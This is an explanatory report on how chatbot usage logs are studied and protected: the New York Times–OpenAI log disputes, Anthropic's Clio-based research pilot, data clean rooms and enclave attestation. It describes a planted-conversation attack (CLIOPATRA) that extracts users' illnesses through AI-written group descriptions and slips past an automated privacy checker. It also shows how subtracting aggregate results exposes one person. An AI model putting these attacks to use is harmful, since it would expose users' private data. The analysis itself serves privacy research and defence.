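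The Times had itself resisted handing over 82,150 chats from ChatExplorer, an internal tool that runs on OpenAI's models, and Wang had refused to make it do so. OpenAI asked why the Times's private details deserved protection when those of people not involved in the lawsuit did not. The cases differ in that the Times had invoked the legal privilege that protects reporters' work. But the comparison shows that chats with names removed still contain a great deal that people, including newspaper staff, would rather keep private.

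The publishers argued that under the protective order, OpenAI could mark the logs confidential or "attorneys' eyes only", and only a small group bound by strict rules could then read them. They said this group had given no cause for concern in two years of litigation. OpenAI answered that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages, even under such an order.

OpenAI's best precedent was *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 appeal about thousands of wiretapped conversations. The appeal court held that the trial judge should have limited disclosure to the relevant ones. It added that a protective order was not enough, because the other side would still receive the conversations. Stein said the case was different because the wiretaps were secret and possibly illegal, whereas ChatGPT users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputes that OpenAI may keep them.

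That distinction explains why ChatGPT users have a weaker claim to privacy than someone whose phone was tapped, since they chose to share their conversations with OpenAI, although not with a newspaper's lawyers. It doesn't explain why anyone needed the chats without copied articles, so the judges had to rely on fair use for that.

### Nineteen billion redactions

In its letter of 14 November, OpenAI warned that if it had to hand over the whole sample, it would strengthen its de-identification, which would take about two more weeks. It gave the publishers the logs on 15 December, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, which OpenAI called "intentionally robust".

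Wang discussed the result at a hearing on 15 January 2026. The publishers quote her as calling it "mind boggling" and saying that OpenAI had added layers of redaction "to the point that the data is unusable". She mentioned more than a thousand redactions for each of 15.4 million logs, and the average is about 1,230. She made these remarks orally and has not issued a written finding that OpenAI broke her order.

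OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January. The publishers say this was a week before the period for gathering evidence ended, but other dates in their motion suggest it ended in late February, which would have left them about a month.

OpenAI says that it set up controls to stop the Times from copying or printing material that is not directly relevant to the case. The publishers had asked for a secure system that they could reach remotely, which would have saved them further trips to San Francisco. The publishers could run their own searches over the sample, which OpenAI's proposal would not have allowed.

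The publishers complain that even the January version masks their own names and web domains, along with other fields, and that this hampered their searches. The invented ferry sentence shows how much damage masking can do:

> We missed the ferry, so [NAME] at the [PLACE] let us wait inside with the dog.

Masking "Morag" alone breaks five of the sentence's 13 five-word runs, and masking "harbour café" as well leaves only four intact. News articles are full of names and places, so a tool that masks them makes copied journalism especially hard to detect. It may also hide the most obvious clue, a user's request for an article from a named newspaper.

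Stronger masking addresses OpenAI's objection that the ordinary process left private details in. But removing more of a chat also leaves less reason to hand it over. OpenAI could have avoided some of the damage to the chats by exempting the publishers' names and domains from masking, since these identify companies rather than users.

### The 88 million older chats

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that these logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles. They can show how often the models repeated articles without the filter, whereas later logs show how often copied text gets past it.

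The number matches two sets of chats, of 78 million and 10 million, that the publishers describe in their later motion. The publishers say OpenAI compiled the sets for Project Giraffe, had the larger one by June 2023 and had removed identifying details. OpenAI had opposed producing the sets, arguing that they were unrepresentative and incomplete and that the work was "massively burdensome".

OpenAI later said that the larger set had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. If that is right, when OpenAI warned two judges in the autumn of 2025 about the danger of showing the publishers 20 million chats, it had already given the publishers access to a computer holding 78 million others. The mistake may have been innocent, but it makes OpenAI's warnings less credible. It also suggests that OpenAI did not know exactly which private conversations it was exposing, which should worry users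 more than the legal dispute.

### What the publishers allege about the missing logs

The publishers' July 2026 sanctions motion covers the logs as well as the training data. They allege that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer chats after the Times sued, making them unsearchable, and destroyed billions more that users had deleted or had chosen not to save. They also allege that OpenAI destroyed almost all of its API logs and kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order.

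A company should normally delete a chat when the user asks, but after 13 May 2025 OpenAI was under a court order not to. Wang said at a hearing in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue" about whether OpenAI had complied.

The publishers had picked some of the deleted chats for the sample. They say that OpenAI replaced more than a million chats (about 5 per cent) because they had been deleted, and another 731,402 because of a "processing error". They put the total at more than two million, or 10 per cent. The figures visible in the public version add up to about 1.7 million, or 8.7 per cent, though the redacted passages may account for the difference.

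How much this matters depends on what the publishers are trying to prove. It can hardly change the finding that verbatim copying is rare. Even if the replaced chats had contained copies at ten times the rate OpenAI's expert found in the sample, they would have added about 21 cases to the 24 he found.

It could matter more for retrieval, in which ChatGPT fetches web pages while answering. The publishers say that the substitutions left too few such chats in the sample, and the two older sets contain none. The sample also lacks any chats that users deleted before it was drawn, and nobody can now check whether people who used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles were especially likely to delete their chats.

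The publishers also accuse OpenAI of hiding that it could search its logs. In May 2025 Monaco, who later testified about Project Giraffe, swore that OpenAI's infrastructure had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. The publishers say OpenAI had already searched its API logs for the examples attached to the Times's complaint, and had tools for examining tens of millions of ChatGPT conversations. Both accounts could be partly true, since searching a prepared set is much easier than searching billions of compressed chats, but someone who wanted to help the court would have mentioned the prepared set.

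The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose, while letting the publishers use the chats to show how ChatGPT works. They also want her to treat it as established that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying, to tell the jury so, and to make OpenAI pay their costs.

In its August reply, OpenAI called the motion an "end run around proving their case", MLex reported. That is a fair description of the second request, which would give the publishers a conclusion that their own experts' figures do not obviously support. If the judge finds that OpenAI broke her orders, barring it from using the sample would be a more proportionate penalty.

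### What the experts found

OpenAI reported in its September brief that its expert searched the 20 million chats for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The brief also includes rates that OpenAI attributes to the publishers' experts. The last column below converts each rate into the equivalent number of chats in a sample of 20 million.

| Whose expert | Rate, according to OpenAI | Equivalent in 20 million chats |
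|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 24 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 22 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 4 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 1.6 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 0.4 |

The rate from The Intercept's expert works out to four-tenths of a chat, so the expert must have used a larger set or counted something else. The rates are therefore not strictly comparable. Still, the experts for the Times and for OpenAI came to almost the same figure, which makes it hard to dismiss as one side's invention. It is also far below the 200 to 1,200 relevant chats the publishers had predicted, although their estimate may have included more than verbatim copies.

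OpenAI puts the longest copied passages at 29 and 43 words. In the authors' case, MLex's *OpenAI moves for judgment against authors' US copyright claims* (2026) quotes the company as saying that at most 0.00007 per cent of logs repeated text from their books, typically a few dozen words.

PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026) reports that all the opening expert reports in the news cases together allege 68 reproductions in 108 million conversations, which is the size of the original sample and the older logs combined. If the 68 include OpenAI's 24, the older chats contained only 44 in 88 million, a lower rate than in the sample. If the filter had been stopping a lot of copying, the older chats should have had the higher rate. But the experts may have used different definitions, so the comparison only hints that the filter wasn't stopping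 much.

The figure of 24 calls for caution for two reasons. First, if OpenAI's expert searched the redacted version of the logs, masked names could have broken up copied passages, hiding some and making others look shorter. Second, a tiny rate can still mean many copies. At 24 in 20 million, ten billion chats would contain about 12,000, so OpenAI can be right that verbatim copying is extremely rare even if the publishers are right that it has happened thousands of times.

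Both sides also tested the models directly. These tests show what the models can reproduce rather than what users usually receive. OpenAI's expert wrote prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. When he used more than 9,400 prompts to try to extract 19 articles, he obtained an average of 2.3 per cent of their text.

The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models that the public cannot use. According to OpenAI, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 per cent of each. The Times alone is suing over about six million articles, so a rate near 2.6 per cent would mean partial copies of more than 150,000 of them.

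OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief of 23 October 2026 (docket no. 2207). PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) noted that the court had not ruled on the brief's arguments. The publishers' own motion for judgment against OpenAI covers training. According to PPC Land, they are holding back the part about what ChatGPT gave its users until the judge decides on sanctions. If she grants their first request, OpenAI will not be able to use the 24 chats or the 20 million.

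## Outside studies of Claude conversations without reading them

Anthropic has tried to let outsiders study its usage logs without showing them any conversations. Its AI model, Claude, reads the conversations and sorts them into groups, and researchers receive only counts and descriptions of the groups. Anthropic introduced this system as Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Three outside research groups used it in 2026. In the New York Times case, by contrast, the publishers' experts received the conversations themselves, although OpenAI had masked parts of them.

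### From a conversation to a count

Suppose the invented island teacher had asked Claude to improve her application letter. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes most of the steps the letter would go through.

1. Anthropic draws a random sample of conversations. The teacher's letter would probably not be in it.
2. Claude reads each sampled conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it. One might be what the user wants. Claude's instructions are to answer in at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other proper nouns, so it might write that the user wanted help with a letter applying for a senior post at a school.
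3. Software turns each of these answers into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts them by a standard method called k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the answers, assigns each answer to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its answers, and repeats. The letter would end up among other job applications. Multiple-choice answers need no sorting, so the software just counts them.
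4. The software drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude reads a sample of answers from each remaining group, and some from just outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description. The name might be "Improve job application letters". Claude then checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information.
6. In outside studies, Anthropic staff read every description before they release it.

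Claude's summary of the conversation should leave out the island. If it doesn't, Claude's description of the group should, because few of the other applicants will live on islands.

### The tests of 2024

Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic tested the system before they published it. Staff reviewed 200 real conversations and judged that Claude had summarised 96 per cent of them accurately. They also found that about 3 per cent of conversations in an average group did not clearly belong there. For a larger test, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages, and the system put 94 per cent of them under the right topic. In a similar test with harmful topics, it put 84 per cent under the right topic.

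All but one of these tests concerned what a conversation was about. It is harder to judge how a user felt or whether Claude behaved well. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) against citing the 2024 figures to support such judgements.

To test privacy, the team used a Claude model to score text from 1 (points to one person) to 5 (points to nobody). In a sample of 5,000 conversations, about 10 per cent of the originals scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5 per cent of Claude's summaries. No group description scored below 4.

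In an earlier test, the checker classified 98 per cent of 1,237 examples correctly. The team made the private examples by adding fictional personal details to harmless descriptions, so the test mainly showed that the checker could find the kinds of detail its designers had thought of.

### The 2026 pilot

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It already knew all three and trusted them to cope with the problems of a pilot. Each group chose its own questions, which Anthropic helped to phrase so that the system could use them. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams reviewed the questions.

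The agreements let Anthropic review the partners' work for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The partners could otherwise publish what they liked. They had about 60 days to analyse their results before sharing drafts, and Anthropic then asked for some corrections to how they described its method.

Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, all from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Stanford and Oxford studied the Claude.ai chatbot. METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and its sample included only conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

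Anthropic left out Team, Enterprise and API customers, which excludes most people whose employers pay for Claude. This is a large gap in research about work.

Anthropic's staff removed or altered some of the group descriptions before the partners saw them.

| Study | Groups removed or altered | Share of conversations affected |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

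Anthropic says it shared most descriptions of misuse and held back only those that explained how users had got round its safeguards. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, the Stanford paper by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), describes what seems to be the same step differently. It reports that Anthropic removed some conversations, fewer than 5 per cent, for not complying with its usage policies. If that is right, anyone who used the Stanford data to measure misuse would underestimate it.

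The Oxford figures don't include one question whose results Anthropic withheld completely. It strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic found the pilot slow and resource-intensive. Computing can't have been the main expense. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that answering one question about 100,000 conversations cost roughly $49. At that rate, 17 questions about 250,000 conversations would cost about $2,000. Staff time is more likely to limit how many researchers can take part.

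### A question about stakes

The Stanford team wanted to know how much was at stake in the tasks people brought to Claude. They told Claude to choose a label after considering how hard the result would be to undo, who would see it, and how much damage a mistake could do.

| Label | Example in the instructions | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Drafting personal notes | 20% |
| Operational | Updating internal documentation | 24% |
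| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% |
| High stakes | A regulatory filing | 12% |

A fifth label, "not applicable", was for conversations without a task that had clear stakes, and 34 per cent of conversations received it.

Claude would probably have labelled the island teacher's letter consequential, because it was going to an outside reader and she could not easily take it back. It would probably have labelled her question about whether to tell a new employer that she takes lithium "not applicable", because the instructions put "pure Q&A with no deliverable" under that label. A wrong answer could have lost her the job, but the study would not have counted the question as a consequential task.

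The study's main result is that 56 per cent of the tasks were consequential or high-stakes. A third of conversations had no task of the kind studied, so this amounts to about 37 per cent of all conversations. Anthropic's summary of the pilot overstates the share as "over half of Claude conversations".

In response to a separate question, Claude labelled 19,447 conversations, or 7.8 per cent, as involving a high-stakes task. Its answers to the first question give almost the same figure, 7.9 per cent (12 per cent of the remaining 66 per cent). Claude therefore seems to have applied the definition consistently, though it could have made the same mistakes both times.

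### What the three groups found

Shao and colleagues found that high-stakes work was most common in legal and financial guidance, where it made up about 24 per cent of conversations. High-stakes conversations were nearly twice as long as ephemeral ones, at 12.4 turns compared with 6.5.

Claude classified 72 per cent of conversations as ones where the user led the work and the AI assisted. People handed over more of the work for presentations, with Claude doing most or all of it in 59 per cent of those conversations.

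About half of all conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. The friction was often useful, and when users challenged the model's reasoning, Claude rated it productive in 81.5 per cent of cases. However, Claude was grading conversations in which a Claude model had taken part.

Only 0.8 per cent of users facing friction restarted the conversation. The system looks at each conversation separately, so it would have missed anyone who gave up and opened a new chat.

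The other two groups had not finished their papers when Anthropic described their early results. The Oxford group found that users were more positive when Claude was warm and more likely to push back when it refused or disagreed. These patterns don't show that Claude's manner changed users' moods, because cheerful users may also draw warmer replies. Claude also judged both sides of each conversation, and rating one side as warm may make it more likely to rate the other as positive.

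METR is trying to measure how much time Claude Code saves. METR's earlier study, *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), divided the estimated time for a task without AI by the estimated time with it, so a task that would take three hours alone and one hour with AI would score three. In the pilot, METR compared Claude's estimates of the time needed without AI to the time the tasks actually took. The early results suggest that newer models save significantly more time.

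METR compared Claude's estimates of task times with developers' real times from an earlier study and found a correlation. This suggests that Claude can tell which tasks take longer, but not that it gets the size of the time saving right. If Claude estimated twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect and METR would report double the real saving. A comparison between old and new models could still be sound if the estimates were equally wrong for both.

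### Can anyone check Claude's labels?

Researchers in the pilot could not compare Claude's answers with the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch, and that the wording of a question can produce misleading groups. In an appendix, it gives the example of a question about users' attitudes to running. Claude has to answer for every conversation, so it might classify someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, on the grounds that reading involves sitting still.

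Likewise, if a question asks what Claude did wrong and doesn't allow the answer "nothing", every conversation will seem to contain a fault. The instructions for naming groups also give preference to names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic advises researchers to use multiple-choice questions to measure how common something is, and to use the open groups only to understand what it looks like.

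Anthropic's own researchers often reword their questions over several weeks. The partners couldn't do this because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, they practised on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that they could read.

The Stanford team tested each question on only ten random WildChat conversations. Claude at first agreed with the team's labels 56 per cent of the time, and the team reworded the questions until it agreed every time. Even on a question that Claude normally answers correctly three times in four, it would get all ten right about 6 per cent of the time, and the team could keep rewording the question and retrying it on the same ten until it did. Some labels may also have had little testing, because if 8 per cent of conversations involve high-stakes work, a random ten will contain none about 43 per cent of the time.

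The team then ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether Claude used the full range of labels. Claude tended to choose the middle of the five-point scales, so they changed three of the scales to six points. They also calculated how evenly Claude spread its labels, from 0 if every conversation got the same label to 1 if all labels were equally common. The question about stakes scored 0.75. This score helps to find questions that don't distinguish between conversations, but it can't show that the labels are right, since labels chosen at random would score 1.

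WildChat is also a poor substitute for Claude's traffic. It contains more casual and creative use, and according to Anthropic, some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

When a behaviour is uncommon, even a low error rate can make a large share of its labels wrong. If Claude had wrongly given the high-stakes label to 4 per cent of ordinary conversations, about half of the 19,447 would be mistakes. Shao and colleagues expect only a small number of wrong labels but say they cannot check this on Claude data.

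Anthropic can check some labels without showing conversations to outsiders. In its study of Claude Code, it compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. More than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did show changes. No such record exists for whether a task was consequential, but the few employees already allowed to read conversations could label several hundred for each question and publish how often their labels differed from Claude's. Staff did something similar in 2024.

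### How independent were the partners?

Anthropic chose the partners, drew the samples, ran and paid for the analysis, and made the final decision about what to share. A researcher whom Anthropic turns down, or whose results it withholds, can't appeal to anyone under this programme, whereas a judge could decide when OpenAI and the news publishers disagreed about access.

Anthropic may well have been right to withhold the results of the Oxford question. But the decision shows how broad the right to review accuracy can be, and nobody outside the company could check those results against the conversations.

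On the other hand, the partners asked their own questions, and Anthropic has published the exact data they received, so other researchers can reanalyse it. The Stanford paper also reports some unwelcome results. It attributes 39 per cent of the friction to the model alone and 19 per cent to the user alone. Users reworked Claude's output less often on high-stakes tasks than on consequential ones, and Shao and colleagues warn that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. These criticisms are fairly mild, and a study that found serious harm would be a better test of the agreements.

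Such a study would be difficult with this version of the system, which can miss rare events because it drops small groups. When Anthropic's safety staff use the system, they turn off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and can trace results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines. Outsiders investigating misuse would have a much less revealing version.

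### The Imperial College test

Before releasing the data, Anthropic asked the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. The testers had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits, with an offer of more if they needed it.

Anthropic gave them a threat model, a document that sets out what an attacker might want and be able to do. The current version lists four harms:

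- linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude
- learning a sensitive fact about an identifiable person
- learning one about a small group, such as a local congregation
- connecting an organisation to its secret plans

The attacker is based on the "motivated intruder" in British data protection guidance, a competent person who will use any public source. Anthropic assumes this person also has the best available AI models.

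The testers did not identify any users or cause any of the listed harms, according to Anthropic. They did link one group to a popular open-source project with high confidence. When many people use the same software tool, a group's description can repeat phrases unique to that tool. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because the testers could not connect the project's use to any person, small group or organisation. Anthropic still plans to change how Claude writes descriptions and to raise the minimum group sizes substantially.

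Anthropic also accepts in its threat model that readers can sometimes work out a number it has hidden. For example, if a group has 100 conversations, and the published figures put 70 per cent at low frustration and 29 per cent at medium, the remaining conversation must be at high frustration. Anthropic treats this as a harm only if it helps to expose someone.

The result is good evidence that a stranger with the published data would struggle to identify anyone, but weaker evidence about an attacker who can influence the data before publication. Anthropic has updated the threat model since the test, so the published version is not exactly the one the testers received.

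### Planted conversations

The most detailed outside criticism is *CLIOPATRA*, by Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026). They work at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google, which competes with Anthropic. They studied an attacker who plants conversations, hoping that a published description will reveal something about a particular user. They tested the attack on their own copy of the system, using invented medical conversations mixed with real ones from WildChat.

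In a copy that ran on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, an attacker who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract their illness with almost complete certainty in up to 65 per cent of cases. With Claude models, the figure was 17 per cent. Both tests used only about 1,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, the attacker succeeded in 2 per cent of cases, even when they knew five symptoms.

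In one test, the attacker extracted illnesses from 163 group descriptions, and the automated privacy checker rejected none of them. Its stated reason was often that age, gender and common symptoms don't identify anyone. But these details can identify a person to someone who already knows them, though perhaps not to a stranger. The 2024 privacy figures relied on the same kind of checker, so they are weaker evidence than they first appear.

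Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access. In its threat model, Anthropic still considers planted conversations possible but impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would not know when to act, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study's design in advance. They also designed a version of the attack to produce results that look harmless to a human reviewer.

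Anthropic is probably right about the data it has released so far, because the attack can work only if the target's conversation is in the sample. If Anthropic samples one conversation in 100, the target's conversation will be left out 99 times out of 100. This protection would weaken if a study sampled a larger share of conversations or focused on a small group of users.

Imperial's testers couldn't try this attack, because they received only finished descriptions. A better test would let outsiders plant conversations in a full-size copy of the system with only invented users. Annamalai and colleagues prefer a system with differential privacy, which resisted their attack better but produces less useful descriptions.

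## Data clean rooms and sealed hardware: the ChatGPT usage study

An AI company's usage log shows what people ask a chatbot, but seldom what they do for a living. To compare how teachers and programmers use it, a researcher has to join the log to employment records, which usually belong to another organisation. Neither organisation will want to hand over its file, so both can load their files into a data clean room, a computing service that joins them and releases only approved summary results.

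### Two tables in one room

Suppose an AI company and a firm that collects employment records want to study how teachers use a chatbot. Each loads a table of five people. (Both tables are invented, and real ones would be far longer.) The AI company's table counts messages sent in March:

| Key | Messages | About health |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | 40 | 2 |
| K2 | 75 | 0 |
| K3 | 20 | 1 |
| K4 | 60 | 31 |
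| K5 | 90 | 4 |

The employment firm's table covers jobs:

| Key | Occupation | Workplace |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Teacher | Mainland |
| K2 | Teacher | Mainland |
| K3 | Teacher | Mainland |
| K4 | Teacher | Island |
| K6 | Nurse | Mainland |

The room needs a shared key to match the rows. Here, both sides made the key by hashing each person's email address with the same program. K1 to K4 appear in both tables, so the room joins those four rows and drops K5 and K6. It would also miss anyone who gave the two organisations different addresses. The people in a joined table may therefore not be typical of the people in the log.

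Hashing does not make the key anonymous, because anyone who knows a person's email address can run the same program and look up the result. The joined table therefore has to stay inside the room.

The two sides agree in advance what kinds of results the room can return. In this example, it returns only totals for groups of at least three people. A researcher who asks about teachers learns that they sent 195 messages, 34 of them about health. If she asks about teachers on the island, she gets no result, because there is only one.

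### How subtraction exposes one person

The researcher can work out the refused answer from two permitted ones. She can learn from the room that all the teachers together sent 34 messages about health and that the mainland teachers sent 3. Both groups are large enough for their totals to be released, but the difference of 31 comes from the island teacher alone. Anyone who sees both totals and knows that this teacher is in the data can tell that she asked about health 31 times in a month, which she might not want her new employer to know.

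Raising the minimum does not solve the problem. With a minimum of 100, the same subtraction still singles out one teacher if 100 of a group of 101 work on the mainland.

The room could reject pairs of queries about nearly identical groups, but a researcher can avoid that rule by using three queries. Suppose the data covers 300 teachers: 120 men, 179 women on the mainland and one woman on the island. The researcher asks for totals for all the teachers, for the men and for the mainland women. Each group has more than 100 people, and no two groups are nearly identical. Subtracting the second and third totals from the first gives the figure for the woman on the island.

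A better defence is to settle the full list of queries before anyone sees a result, so that someone can check them together. Random noise also helps. If the room added a random number between −20 and 20 to each total, the subtraction could give anything from −9 to 71. That much noise would ruin a total of 34 but would hardly affect a total of 34,000. The room must also limit repeated queries, because someone could average out the noise by asking the same question a thousand times.

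### Matching ChatGPT users to their jobs

OpenAI used a clean room for part of a large study of its own users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers use of the chatbot from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Six of the seven authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, and the seventh was the Harvard economist David Deming.

The main sample was a random selection of messages that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. It contained 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. It excluded business accounts and, as Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025), minors.

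Nobody on the team read the messages. Software removed identifying details, and a language model then labelled each message from five fixed lists. For one list, the model decided whether the message was probably part of someone's work. Its instructions gave "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The other lists covered the topic, the quality of the interaction, the work activity, and whether the user was asking for information, wanted a task done or was just expressing something. The longest list had 333 categories, nearly all from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations.

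Fixed labels are safer than the free-form descriptions that Anthropic's tool writes, because a label can't contain a person's name. But they can't reveal a use of ChatGPT that nobody thought to put on the list.

The team used the clean room to compare users by occupation and education. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Here’s What People Actually Do With ChatGPT*, an outside vendor held the data, and the researchers could run only pre-approved queries that returned aggregates. Under the privacy rules quoted in *How People Use ChatGPT*, nobody on the team had direct access to individual users' demographic data, and no analysis reported on a group of fewer than 100 users.

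The approval step is probably the more important protection, since a minimum of 100 would not stop subtraction by itself. Rounding the published percentages also helps. If 100 people send equal numbers of messages, one person can change a percentage by at most one point, which rounding can easily hide.

A stranger would therefore have little chance of identifying anyone from the published results. The joined data the vendor holds is a bigger risk, because a record linking someone's job to their chat topics is sensitive even without the text of the chats.

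### What the employment data added

The researchers did not need the clean room for most of the study's best-known findings, such as the growth in messages unrelated to work from 53 per cent of the total in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. They estimated users' gender from their first names and used the ages users had declared.

The comparisons by occupation and education did depend on the join. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025) quotes the main figures, before adjustment for differences such as age:

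| Occupation | Messages related to work | Technical help, as a share of work messages |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-related | 57% | 37% |
| Management and business | 50% | About 8% |
| Engineering and science | 48% | 16% |
| Other professional, such as education and health care | 44% | About 8% |
| Non-professional | 40% | About 8% |

Work accounted for 37 per cent of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46 per cent from those with one and 48 per cent from those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved these differences.

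Writing made up about half of work messages in management and business, in the other professions and in non-professional jobs. People in computer-related jobs asked for information or advice more often, in 47 per cent of their work messages, compared with 32 per cent for non-professional workers.

Chatterji and colleagues also ranked the work activities within each occupation. Making decisions and solving problems came first or second in every occupation with enough data to rank two activities. Even people in education used ChatGPT for this more than for training or teaching others. The ranking has many blanks because the researchers left out any activity with too few users to meet the privacy rules.

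The people in the joined data may not be typical ChatGPT users. In that data, at least 37 per cent of messages from each education group were about work. Among all consumer messages, the share fell from 47 per cent in June 2024 to 27 per cent in June 2025. The two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same period, but they suggest that people with a matching employment record use ChatGPT for work more than others do.

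The labels are also uncertain. A critical blog post, also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, points out that the team checked its classifiers on only 149 conversations from WildChat. Human raters often disagreed about the right label. Their agreement was 0.46 for topics and 0.13 for the quality of the interaction, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The blogger also invented a conversation about work that ended with a casual remark, and the classifier labeled it as non-work.

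Such mistakes matter more if they are more common in some occupations than in others. A programmer's message usually contains code and looks like work, but a teacher who asks how volcanoes form could be preparing a lesson or just be curious. If the model missed more of the teachers' work messages than the programmers', the table exaggerates the gap between the two groups. The researchers could not check this by reading a few hundred teachers' messages, because their own rules prohibited them from reading any.

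The study also misses work that people do on accounts their employers pay for. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) covers some of that work, linking job titles to 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that use ChatGPT Enterprise.

Microsoft used similar protections to study conversations with its workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot. For *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), researchers analysed the conversations in an "eyes-off" environment, where no one could read the raw text and only aggregate results could leave, after a privacy review. Strict output rules can evidently be useful even when one company holds all the data.

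Outsiders can follow some of these trends themselves. OpenAI has published statistics based on 100,000 consumer messages for each month from July 2024 to December 2025. But people who download the statistics can't run new analyses on the underlying messages.

### The FTC's warning

Clean rooms were popular in marketing well before anyone used one to study chatbots. Keegan (2023), in *What Are “Data Clean Rooms”?*, called them data brokers' latest privacy buzzword. On 13 November 2024, staff in two offices of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, published a warning about them, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Questions Data Clean Room Privacy Promises*.

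FTC staff wrote that clean rooms "are not rooms, do not clean data" and mostly do not protect privacy by default. The protection comes from rules on what people may analyse and export, which companies have to set up themselves. Many services start by giving both parties full access to all the data, so a company that forgets a setting can expose everything.

Some companies also use clean rooms to trade in personal data. A business can match its customer list against another company's and buy only the records that fill gaps in its profiles. The clean room keeps the seller from revealing records the buyer hasn't paid for, but it doesn't protect the people in those records. It also adds another place where data can leak. The staff gave the example of a service without two-factor authentication, where one stolen password could expose millions of people's data.

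Using a clean room does not change a company's legal duties, so a disclosure that would be unlawful by other means is also unlawful through a clean room. In 2023 IAB Tech Lab, an advertising standards body, put the responsibility for compliance on whoever contributes the data. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) noted that the FTC's complaint against the data broker X-Mode pointed to possible duties for recipients too. An AI company that brings in employment records may therefore be unable to leave all the legal checks to the supplier.

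AdExchanger's *The FTC Thinks Data Clean Rooms May Have A Few Dusty Corners* pointed out that the warning was a staff blog post with no commissioner's name on it, not an enforcement action. The post's main point is still hard to dispute, because two services that are both called clean rooms can have completely different rules. The ChatGPT study compares well with the practices the post criticises, since the researchers took out aggregates rather than individual records. Readers can judge that only because Chatterji and colleagues published their rules.

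### Proving which program ran

In an ordinary clean room, the operator's staff could get around the rules by copying the joined table or quietly changing the minimum group size. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor meant to prevent this. It keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read the data while a program is using it.

People who send data to an enclave also need to know that it is genuine and is running the program they agreed to. They find out through remote attestation, which would work like this for the two tables of teachers:

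1. The operator starts the enclave from a file containing all its software, including the minimum group size of three. The processor calculates a hash of the file.
2. The enclave creates two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt data, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can decrypt it.
3. The processor issues a certificate containing the hash and the public key. It signs the certificate with a secret key that belongs to the hardware and that the operator can't extract.
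4. The AI company and the employment firm check the signature, which only genuine hardware could have produced. They then compare the hash with that of the program they approved. If the operator had changed the minimum from three to one, the hashes would not match.
5. Each side encrypts its table so that only this enclave can decrypt it, and sends it in.
6. The enclave joins the tables, answers the permitted queries and can issue another certificate that ties the answers to the program and the data.

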